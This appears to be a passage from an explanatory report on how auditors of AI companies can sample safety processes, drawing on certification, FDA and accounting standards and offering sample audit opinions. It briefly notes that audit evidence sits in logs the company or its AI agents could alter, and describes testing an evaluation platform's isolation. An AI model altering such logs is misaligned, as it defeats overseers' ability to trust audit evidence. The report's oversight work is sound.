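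If the certifier or the company's internal auditors find a fault at one site, the company has to investigate whether other sites have it too. The certifier must then visit more sites, or visit them more often, until it is satisfied that the company has regained control. A major fault at any site blocks the certificate for all 100 sites until the company corrects it, and the company can't get around this by dropping that site from the application.

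IAF also forbids certificates that suggest a single site is certified, because the certificate is for the organisation's system. The claim is therefore narrower than "all 100 branches are adequate", although a customer who sees the certificate in a branch window may not realise this.

### What ten clean visits show

If the certifier chose all 10 sites at random and found no faults, the hypergeometric calculation used earlier for the remainder would give an upper limit of 24 faulty sites among the 100. But only 3 have to be chosen at random. Suppose the certifier picks 7 sites deliberately, draws 3 at random from the other 93, and finds no faults at any of the 10. The random visits then give an upper limit of 58 faulty sites among the 93. Results from the 7 deliberate visits, like those for the top group, can't be projected to the rest.

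The strength of the evidence also depends on the size of the organisation, even if every visit is random:

| Sites | Visits under the square-root rule | Upper limit if all visits are random and clean | As a share of all sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 10 | 40% |
| 100 | 10 | 24 | 24% |
| 400 | 20 | 54 | 14% |
| 1,700 | 42 | 115 | 7% |

Under the square-root rule, a certifier has much weaker evidence about a chain of 25 shops than about one of 1,700, so a rule designed to reach a fixed level of confidence would set sample sizes differently.

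Repeated audits help somewhat. If the certifier never returns to the same site, it will have visited 22 of the 100 before the first renewal. For the other 78, it has to rely on head office, which is reasonable only if head office finds and corrects faults in the branches. The certifier can check this by comparing its own findings at the 10 sites with what head office had already found there.

### Systems instead of products in drug plants

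The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories that may make dozens of medicines. FDA's *Drug Manufacturing Inspections* (2017), compliance program 7356.002, divides a plant's work into six systems: quality, facilities and equipment, materials, production, packaging and labelling, and laboratory control. FDA's *Program 7346.832* (2026) still refers inspectors to 7356.002.

Inspectors may apply a finding about a system to all the products that use it. A plant should receive, test and store its raw materials in the same way whichever medicine they go into, so an inspector can judge the materials system by following a few products through it. Inspectors first consider products that are hard to make safely, such as medicines with a very low dose, and give lower priority to products like calamine lotion. They can also look separately at anything that only some products need, such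 as the production of water for injections.

The number of systems depends on the plant's record:

- A full inspection normally covers at least four of the six systems. New plants get one, and so do plants that have drifted in and out of compliance or made important changes.
- An abbreviated inspection normally covers at least two. It is generally for plants with a satisfactory record and little change since the last visit.

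Both kinds of inspection must include the quality system, through which the plant approves procedures and investigates complaints and failures. In abbreviated inspections, FDA managers should rotate the other systems from one visit to the next. If inspectors add only one other system each time, they need five visits to cover them all.

The inference from an inspected system to an unexamined product is fairly strong, because the product passes through that system. The inference from two inspected systems to the whole plant is weaker. Inspectors learn little from a good laboratory about whether the packaging line mixes up labels, so they have to rely on the quality system and on the plant's history.

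A failure counts for more than a pass. If one system is out of control, the FDA considers the whole plant out of control. If the agency then issues a warning letter, it should classify every type of product made there as unacceptable. When the letter follows an abbreviated inspection, the next inspection should be a full one.

### Locations that an accountant may leave out

Under PCAOB's *AS 2101*, in the wording that takes effect on 15 December 2026, financial auditors match the attention they give each of a company's locations to that location's risk, rather than using a square-root rule. Relevant factors include how far the company centralises its records, how well managers supervise the location, and how often anyone monitors it.

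PCAOB's *AS 2201*, which covers audits of financial controls, allows auditors to drop locations from consideration if those locations present no reasonable possibility, "individually or when aggregated with others", of a serious error in the company's accounts. Suppose an error of $10 million would be serious, and each of 30 small offices could plausibly misstate its figures by $500,000. Together the offices could be wrong by $15 million, so the auditor can't drop all 30, even though no single office could cause a serious error. Auditors must also consider risks that the offices share, such as a fault in a common payroll program that could affect all of them at once.

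This rule is the most useful of the three for the remainder because it makes the auditor add up the expected harm of everything left out. In the earlier example, each of the 100 lower-ranked processes had an expected harm of 0.02 a year. If the board committee decided that a total of 0.1 a year was too little to matter, the auditor could leave out 5 of them, but not all 100.

For lower-risk locations that still matter, the auditor may first test company-wide controls, including those meant to ensure that every location has suitable controls. If those tests provide enough evidence, the auditor needn't test at each location. The auditor can also visit fewer locations if the company's internal auditors are doing relevant work there. The auditor should vary the testing from year to year.

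The standard has a similar rule for automated controls. An auditor who tested a program last year may conclude that it still works without repeating the test, as long as the program has not changed and the company's controls over program changes, access and computer operations are effective and still being tested. After some time the auditor has to test the program again. The auditor also needs to consider the data the program uses, since a program that calculates interest correctly will give wrong answers if someone corrupts its table of rates.

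As with the FDA, one failure can decide the result for the whole company. If a fault anywhere leaves a reasonable possibility that a serious error will go unnoticed, the auditor must give an adverse opinion on the company's financial controls.

### The standard for certifying AI management

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, is the international standard for certifiers that audit companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. It adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifiers (ISO, 2025). Its contents page lists a clause on multi-site sampling (ISO/IEC, 2025).

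That clause appears to contain no sample size of its own. A checklist from India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB), the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), combines the general rules with the additions for AI, but lists only the general rule for multi-site sampling. Under that rule, the certifier must document the reason for its sampling plan, and sampling is not appropriate where sites carry out different activities. The square-root rule still applies to certifiers that NABCB accredits for AI, because NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria For Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026) makes MD 1 binding on them.

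The square-root rule doesn't help an auditor choose among 120 safety processes, because it applies to sites, and an AI company might run all 120 processes from one office. MD 1 also requires certifiers to audit every process within the certificate's scope. A certifier may group the 120 processes under broader headings, but MD 1 doesn't allow it to skip 100 of them because the top 20 were adequate.

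The Standards Council of Canada, which accredits certifiers there, ran a pilot before ISO/IEC 42001 came out. According to *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025), one lesson was that the standard is intentionally general. For higher-risk uses, certifiers should combine it with sector-specific schemes that add testable criteria and sampling rules, as schemes in food safety and forestry already do. Frontier AI safety is an obvious candidate for such a scheme.

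### Conditions for extending a finding

The three sets of rules have a good deal in common:

| Condition | Certification of many sites | Drug plants | Financial audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | A single management system under central authority | Products pass through the inspected system | Company-wide controls and centralised records count in favour |
| Similar work | Very similar at every site open to sampling | The same controls for different products | Not required, because risk decides |
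| Tested central monitoring | Audit of the central function every year | Quality system in every inspection | Tests of company-wide controls |
| Random visits | At least 25% of the sample | Not required, but systems rotate | Not required, but tests vary each year |
| Effect of a serious failure | No certificate for any site until corrected | Whole plant out of control | Adverse opinion on the company's controls |

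The first two conditions make the controls correlated across sites, which gives the inspector a reason to expect that a good result at one site holds at another. Central monitoring is needed to detect when a site stops following the common system. If the inspector doesn't test that monitoring, the company's assurance that it checks all its sites remains unverified.

Random visits can reveal that the common system exists mainly on paper. Only the certification rule requires them, and its minimum of 25% is low.

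The auditor should also agree with the company in advance that a failure will reopen the finding for every process it covers. Otherwise the company benefits from extending good results to other processes without having to extend bad results too.

### Evaluations run on one platform

Suppose 40 of the 100 lower-ranked processes are evaluations, each testing a model for a different kind of dangerous behaviour. The company runs them all on one platform, which loads the model version due for release, cuts off internet access, applies the settings, records the score and blocks the release if a result is missing. A central team maintains the platform and checks every run for errors.

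This arrangement may qualify. The auditor first tests the platform, for instance by trying to reach the internet from inside a test environment and trying to release a model with one result missing. To test the central team's monitoring, the auditor sets up a run with the wrong model version in a copy of the platform to see whether anyone notices. The auditor then reviews some of the 40 evaluations in depth. The square-root rule would require 7, with only 2 of them chosen at random. If the auditor instead picks all 7 at random and finds them adequate, the upper limit on inadequate evaluations is 12 of the 40.

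The test of the platform supports a stronger but narrower conclusion. If the platform isolates every run the same way and no team can override it, the auditor can report that isolation works for all 40 evaluations. The platform doesn't affect whether the biology questions are difficult enough or the threshold for cyberattacks is sensible. Those choices differ between evaluations, much as only some of a drug plant's products use water for injections. The auditor has to review them separately or rely on the limit of 12.

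Evaluations that an outside partner runs on its own computers don't belong among the 40, even if the company lists them under the same heading. The misconfigured tests behind Anthropic's 2026 break-ins came from such a partner.

The accountants' rule for automated controls would let the auditor rely on last year's test of the platform if the company has good controls over changes and can prove that nobody altered the program or its table of thresholds. But AI companies change their software often, so the auditor will probably have to repeat the test.

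If one of the 7 evaluations turns out to have run with internet access, the auditor has to find out why. If an engineer could switch off the isolation for that evaluation, engineers could probably do the same for the other 39, and the auditor must withdraw the finding about isolation for all 40. If the fault was in the wording of one set of questions, the auditor can keep the finding about the platform, but that evaluation is inadequate and the limit of 12 no longer applies.

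### Unlike processes run by separate teams

The other 60 processes include incident response, checks on suppliers, the security of backup copies and a channel for staff to report concerns. Different teams run them with different tools. They may all follow the company's safety policy and report to the same executive, but this doesn't make them a single system that can be judged by checking a few of its parts. The people who investigate staff complaints could do excellent work while the supplier checks are useless.

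Under MD 1, if sites do significantly different work, a certifier has to visit all of them in the first audit and at each renewal, and 30% of them in each year between. For 60 unlike processes, that would mean 60 reviews in the first year and 18 in each of the next two. Financial auditors could leave some processes out, but only if those were too minor to matter even when combined.

An auditor without time to review all 60 processes can review a random sample of them. The statistical limit holds if each process has a known chance of selection, even if the processes differ. MD 1 is stricter because the certifier makes so few random visits and relies on the common system for the rest. Without a common system, a random sample can support a claim about how many of the 60 processes are inadequate, but not that any particular unreviewed process works.

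A strong central safety office could change this. If its staff reviewed each of the 60 processes every year, the auditor could test the office by repeating some of those reviews and planting a few faults. If the office did well, its reviews would be evidence about all 60 processes. But an office that only collects a yearly form from each team isn't reviewing the processes, so the auditor would learn nothing about them from testing how well it collects forms.

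The auditor may therefore treat the two groups differently, as MD 1 allows when only some of an organisation's sites do similar work. The good result for the platform's isolation applies only to the 40 evaluations, not to the other 60 processes.

### Convention or measured accuracy?

A sceptic could object that inspectors settled on these rules because they were affordable, and there is good evidence for this. IAF says that an audit under MD 1 should give adequate confidence and also be economically "practical and feasible". MD 1 does not derive the square root or give a confidence level. The FDA's *Compliance Program Guidance Manual Program 7356.002* (2002) was more direct, explaining that the agency lacked the resources to audit everything at every plant. The 2017 edition says only that doing so is not practical.

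The results of these inspections also can't show how often inspectors draw the wrong conclusion about the systems or sites they skip. According to slides from FDA (2023), inspectors typically find more than 90–95% of drug manufacturers compliant, but that figure comes from the same partial inspections whose accuracy is in question. To measure the error rate, someone would have to inspect what the first inspectors skipped and count the faults.

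Defenders can reply that the company has to check every branch itself, and that the inspector's visits test whether it does. Because all 100 branches can lose their certificate over one bad branch, head office has a strong reason to find that branch before the inspector does. A customer is probably better off with a certificate based on 10 visits, an audited head office and the threat of losing the certificate than with no inspection at all.

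That reply justifies using the rules but not attaching a number to them. An AI safety auditor should adopt the conditions but replace the square root with the hypergeometric calculation, which gives a limit that readers can check.

The reply is also less convincing for AI than for medicines. Before the FDA inspects a plant, it compiles a file of the plant's recalls, customer complaints and reports of defective products, which may reveal a fault that earlier inspectors missed. An AI company may have no comparable signal for its most serious risks, because a weak safeguard against biological weapons produces no complaints until somebody tries to exploit it.

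MD 1 does create the data for a partial test. A certifier with 200 clients, each with 100 sites, makes at least 600 random visits during the clients' first audits. It could publish how often those visits found a major fault that head office had missed, which would give an estimate for the sites nobody visited. Auditors of AI companies could record the same figure from their first year.

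## Handling failures and wording the opinion

In the running example, every process reviewed so far has been adequate. Real reviews will find some inadequate ones, so the auditor should decide in advance what a failure will change. Suppose the auditor has reviewed the top group and a random 20 of the other 100 processes, and one of those 20 is inadequate.

### One inadequate process in the random sample

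To find the new upper limit, the auditor works out how likely a sample of 20 would be to contain one inadequate process or none:

- if 19 of the 100 are inadequate, the chance is 6.2%;
- if 20 are inadequate, it is just under 5%.

The auditor can rule out 20 but not 19, so the upper limit rises from 12 to 19, counting the process found. Further failures raise it in similar steps:

| Inadequate processes in the random 20 | Best estimate for the 100 | Upper limit, counting those found |
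|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 1 | 5 | 19 |
| 2 | 10 | 26 |
| 3 | 15 | 32 |

The company will probably offer to fix the faulty process and ask the auditor to keep the original conclusion. The repair is worth making, but it fixes only one process, and as many as 18 of the 80 unreviewed processes may still be inadequate. The limit of 12 depended on finding no inadequate processes in the sample, and a later repair doesn't change what the auditor found.

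Replacing the failed process with a fresh draw would be a worse mistake, because an auditor who replaces every failure will always finish with 20 adequate processes. Even if 40 of the 100 were inadequate, finding 20 adequate ones would take only about 33 reviews. If a single replacement is enough, the auditor has reviewed 21 processes and found one inadequate, and the upper limit is still 19.

The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, allows auditors to replace a sampled item only if the test doesn't apply to it, as with a cheque that the company properly cancelled (*ISA (UK) 530*, 2025). The equivalent here would be a process that the company had closed down before the audit period began.

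The auditor may also extend the sample, as long as every result counts. If 11 more random reviews were all clean, the total would be one inadequate process in 31, and the usual calculation would again give a limit of 12. But the auditor would have stopped at 20 if the first batch had been clean, so the company has had two chances to pass. If 13 processes were inadequate, it would pass at one stage or the other 6.9% of the time. Accounting for both chances raises the limit to 14. An auditor who expects a failure or two should plan the stages in advance.

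### Finding the cause

The calculation treats all failures alike, but their causes matter too. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, the auditor should consider whether a deviation was an error or an irregularity (a deliberate act), whether it came from carelessness or a misunderstanding, and how it might affect the rest of the audit. The cause determines where the auditor looks next:

| Cause | Example | Where to look next |
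|---|---|---|
| Isolated slip | A stand-in forgot one test while a colleague was on leave | Other runs of the same process, especially during absences |
| Shared tool | The alert system drops messages at weekends | The tool, then every process that depends on it |
| Misunderstood rule | A team thinks the release rule covers only new models | Everyone who applies the rule, and the training or template they learned it from |
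| Concealment | Someone backdated an approval | Everything that relies on evidence from the people involved, including clean reviews |

Managers will often say that a failure was an isolated slip. Sometimes they are right, and one slip doesn't necessarily make a process inadequate. In the PCAOB's 60-item example, described earlier, the auditor probably could not accept the control after finding two or more deviations. The example doesn't cover a single deviation, which would put the upper limit on the deviation rate at about 7.7%, above the tolerable 5%.

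If the auditor judges the process inadequate, the failure still counts even if someone calls it isolated. The FRC standard allows auditors to treat a failure as unrepresentative only in "extremely rare" circumstances. They must first do enough extra work to be highly certain that it doesn't affect the other items, so a manager's assurance is not enough.

If a shared tool caused the failure, the auditor can review every process that uses it. Suppose 15 of the 100 processes depend on the faulty alert system, and the random sample included 3 of them. By reviewing the other 12, the auditor learns how many of the 15 are inadequate. The other 17 reviews in the sample found no inadequate processes. Those 17 are a random sample of the 85 processes that don't use the system, which gives an upper limit of 12 inadequate processes among the 85.

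This is fair if the auditor mapped the shared causes before the reviews began. Someone who looks for a boundary afterwards can always find a feature that distinguishes the failed process from those that passed.

People pass a misunderstood rule on to each other, so the auditor should ask staff in other teams to explain the rule before telling them the correct reading.

Concealment is the most serious cause, because the upper limit depends on the reviewers recognising inadequate processes. Someone who altered one record may also have altered the records behind several clean reviews. The auditor should recheck those reviews against records that the people involved could not edit. If no such records exist, the auditor may be unable to give any opinion.

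### A failure in the top group

A failure in the top group counts as only one inadequate process. The auditor chose those 20 processes for their risk and reviewed them all, so the auditor can't project the result to the remainder. The upper limit for the remainder stays at 12 if the random sample there found no failures.

The failure can still have a cause that affects other processes. Suppose a high-ranked capability test is inadequate because its set-up script leaves out web browsing, and 8 lower-ranked tests use the same script. The auditor should check all 8, whether or not the random sample included them.

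The auditor should also report any failure that the company repairs before publication. Brundage and colleagues expect AI companies to be able to fix problems at that stage, which is good for safety. But if the report describes only the repaired process, readers will assume all 20 passed the first time.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) sets out standard wording for how much confidence an accountant's opinion should give. It is an international standard for examining subjects other than past financial accounts, such as a company's compliance with a law. Other professionals may use it if they meet equally demanding rules on ethics and quality control. It distinguishes limited from reasonable assurance, and the lowest of the AI Assurance Levels described earlier is also called "limited".

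For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. The auditor then words the conclusion as a positive statement, such as "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law."

For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk and does less work, perhaps relying more on interviews and testing fewer items. In the conclusion, the auditor reports only whether a problem turned up, for example that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the entity broke the law. The auditor must state in the report that the assurance is substantially lower, and usually describes the work in more detail so that readers can judge it. If the auditor finds signs of a serious problem, they must still investigate until they can settle the matter.

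The word "limited" in "limited assurance" describes how thoroughly the auditor looked, not how much of the company the opinion covers. An auditor who reviewed only the top 20 of 120 processes could truthfully write that nothing had come to their attention to suggest any of the 120 was inadequate. This would mislead readers, because the auditor did nothing that could have revealed a fault in the other 100. The IAASB requires even limited assurance to be meaningful, and a list of process names and ranks is not enough to meet that requirement.

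The standard lets an auditor give separate conclusions at different levels of assurance. An auditor might give reasonable assurance about the top group after reviewing it in depth, and limited assurance about the other 100 processes after reading their documents and interviewing the people who run them.

If evidence is missing, the auditor can give a qualified conclusion, which applies "except for" the affected part. For example, if a company refuses to show its incident records, the auditor could exclude incident response from the conclusion. If the gap could affect most of the conclusion, the auditor should decline to give one or withdraw from the audit.

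### The evidence each conclusion needs

The auditor can now return to the four conclusions from the start of the running example:

| Conclusion | Evidence needed | Enough after the top group alone? | Enough after a clean random 20 as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 processes in the top group are adequate | In-depth reviews of all 20, by reviewers with a tested catch rate | Yes | Yes |
| Few of the other 100 are inadequate | A number for "few", and a random sample large enough to rule out more | No | Yes, if "few" means up to 12 and reviewers miss nothing |
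| None of the 100 is inadequate | Clean reviews of at least 95 drawn at random, by reviewers who miss almost nothing | No | No |
| The company's risk is acceptable | A complete list, evidence on how the processes work together, an estimate of the remaining harm, and a decision on how much harm is acceptable | No | No |

If the board or a regulator has set an acceptable level of harm, the auditor can report whether the evidence shows that the company is below it.

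### Three sample opinions

Suppose the audit covers the first half of 2027, and the reviewers recognised 18 of 20 planted faults in a trial beforehand. If the auditor reviews only the top group, the opinion could read:

> We reviewed in depth the 20 processes ranked highest for risk on the company's list of 120. In our opinion, each of the 20 was adequate in design and operation, in all material respects, from 1 January to 30 June 2027. We did not review the other 100 processes and give no conclusion about them.

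The words in bold would overstate it:

> We reviewed the company's **most dangerous** processes and found its **safety programme** adequate **overall**.

The terms "safety programme" and "overall" also cover the 100 unreviewed processes. "Most dangerous" implies that the ranking is correct, although someone may have scored a process wrongly.

After a clean random sample of 20 from the remainder, the auditor could replace the last sentence of the first opinion with:

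> We also reviewed 20 processes that a computer drew at random from the other 100, and found none of them inadequate. We are 95% confident that no more than 14 of the 100 were inadequate, assuming that our reviewers miss one inadequate process in ten. If they miss three in ten, the figure is 18.

An overstated version would be:

> Our random sample **confirms**, with **95% confidence**, that the **remaining processes** are adequate.

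The 95% applies to the limit of 14. If the opinion omits the limit, some readers will think that 95% of the processes are adequate, and others will think there is a 95% chance that all of them are.

Suppose 40 of the 100 lower-ranked processes are evaluations that run on one platform, as in the previous section, and the auditor has tested the platform directly. The auditor could add:

> The company runs 40 of these 100 processes on one evaluation platform. In our opinion, on 30 June 2027 the platform cut off internet access for all 40, and no team could override the cutoff. Our test did not cover the questions or thresholds in each evaluation.

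An overstated version would be:

> The platform **keeps** all 40 evaluations **safe**, so **they are adequate**.

The present tense suggests that the finding will continue to hold. The auditor tested only isolation, so the limit of 14 also stays the same.

### What the report should disclose

The opinion itself has to be short, so the rest of the report should give readers what they need to judge it:

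- the list of processes, who compiled it, and which other records the auditor checked it against;
- who ranked the processes, by what criteria, and whether the auditor scored them separately;
- how the auditor chose each process, and whether the company could have foreseen the choice;
- how deep the reviews went, including interviews, repeated tests and the result of any trial with planted faults;
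- which failures the auditor assumed to be independent, and the evidence for that assumption;
- what the auditor did not review, and whether the reason was time, relevance or a refusal of access;
- the date or change after which the opinion lapses.

The report should also explain how independent the auditor and the evidence are. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that professional codes treat an auditor as either independent or not, based on personal and financial ties. It argues for grading independence instead, partly because most of the evidence comes from the system under audit, in logs that the company or its AI agents could alter. An auditor could therefore state which logs the company could edit, and whether any AI model that helped with the reviews came from the company.

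Most people will see only a summary. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company publish one with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. Under the IAASB standard, an auditor may not report through a symbol alone, so a badge on the company's website would need a written report that readers can easily find, such as through a link.

### When the opinion lapses

According to the IAASB, a conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period examined, because controls can become inadequate when conditions change and staff can become less careful. The company may also change the process soon after the auditor signs. The auditor has no duty to keep checking after the report date, but must respond if they learn of facts that might have changed the report.

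Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion in an AI audit to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse automatically after a material change. They acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed on which changes are material.

For the statistical limit, the auditor can assume that every process the company changes or adds is inadequate. If the limit was 14 and the company has since changed 6 of the 100 processes, up to 20 could now be inadequate. The auditor and the board committee could agree in advance that the opinion lapses when the figure passes 20, or after a year if that comes first. A change to a shared tool should count as a change to every process that uses it, so replacing the evaluation platform would count as 40 changes and end the opinion at once.

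### Do current AI assessments deserve the name "audit"?

The accord of September 2026 let the companies use an external "auditor or evaluator", but in the December commitments that Stan reported, each company promises to hire an "auditor". That word raises expectations. Brundage and colleagues note that even in finance, the public tends to think an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, which is more than auditors promise.

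Some researchers think most AI assessments don't yet qualify as audits. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed research on what it calls system integration audits and concluded that they resemble evaluations more than formal audits. Most had no external, independent auditor, their criteria varied, and over 66% were only concepts or proposals. The review covers published research, so it offers little evidence about the work that companies now commission privately.

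Reporting on AI safety evaluations gives similar grounds for doubt. Evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* said there are no standards for how they work with companies or what their reports include. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had agreed on five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model before release but got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

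Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing in their full sense "does not yet exist", but they count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at their lowest level. They accept that some other fields would not call such work an audit. A looser use of the word is understandable in a new field, but it could let a company advertise that it had passed an audit in which the auditor took most of its statements on trust. A company that says it has been audited should always state the level.

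Sources also disagree about what "audit" should cover. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for examining the technology and "assurance" for examining both the technology and the company's processes. It prefers "assurance" partly because "audit" suggests a punitive inspection after something has gone wrong. The IAASB standard reserves "audit" for past financial accounts, so under its terms an examination of AI safety would be an assurance engagement, however well it was done. But accountants have no special claim to the word, which certifiers and safety inspectors have long used more broadly.

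Several participants in the dispute have a commercial interest in its outcome. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) criticises the accord for not defining who may assess the companies or what independence requires. The article discloses that Desai heads Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Stricter rules on qualifications could bring the firm more business. The accountants' institute AICPA has launched a joint service with AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. Staff of AIUC and several evaluation organisations helped write Brundage's paper, which calls for many more audits. Accenture, whose staff evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company, also promotes business use of Anthropic's products, according to NPR.

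These interests don't make the arguments wrong. Desai warns that customers might mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broader endorsement, which is the danger with 20 good results out of 120. But readers should be wary of any definition of "audit" that fits only the services its author sells.

An assessment can reasonably be called an audit if the examiner is independent of the company, the criteria were set before the work began, and there is enough evidence for the conclusion. An assessment that doesn't meet all three conditions can still be useful, but "evaluation" or "review" would describe it more accurately.
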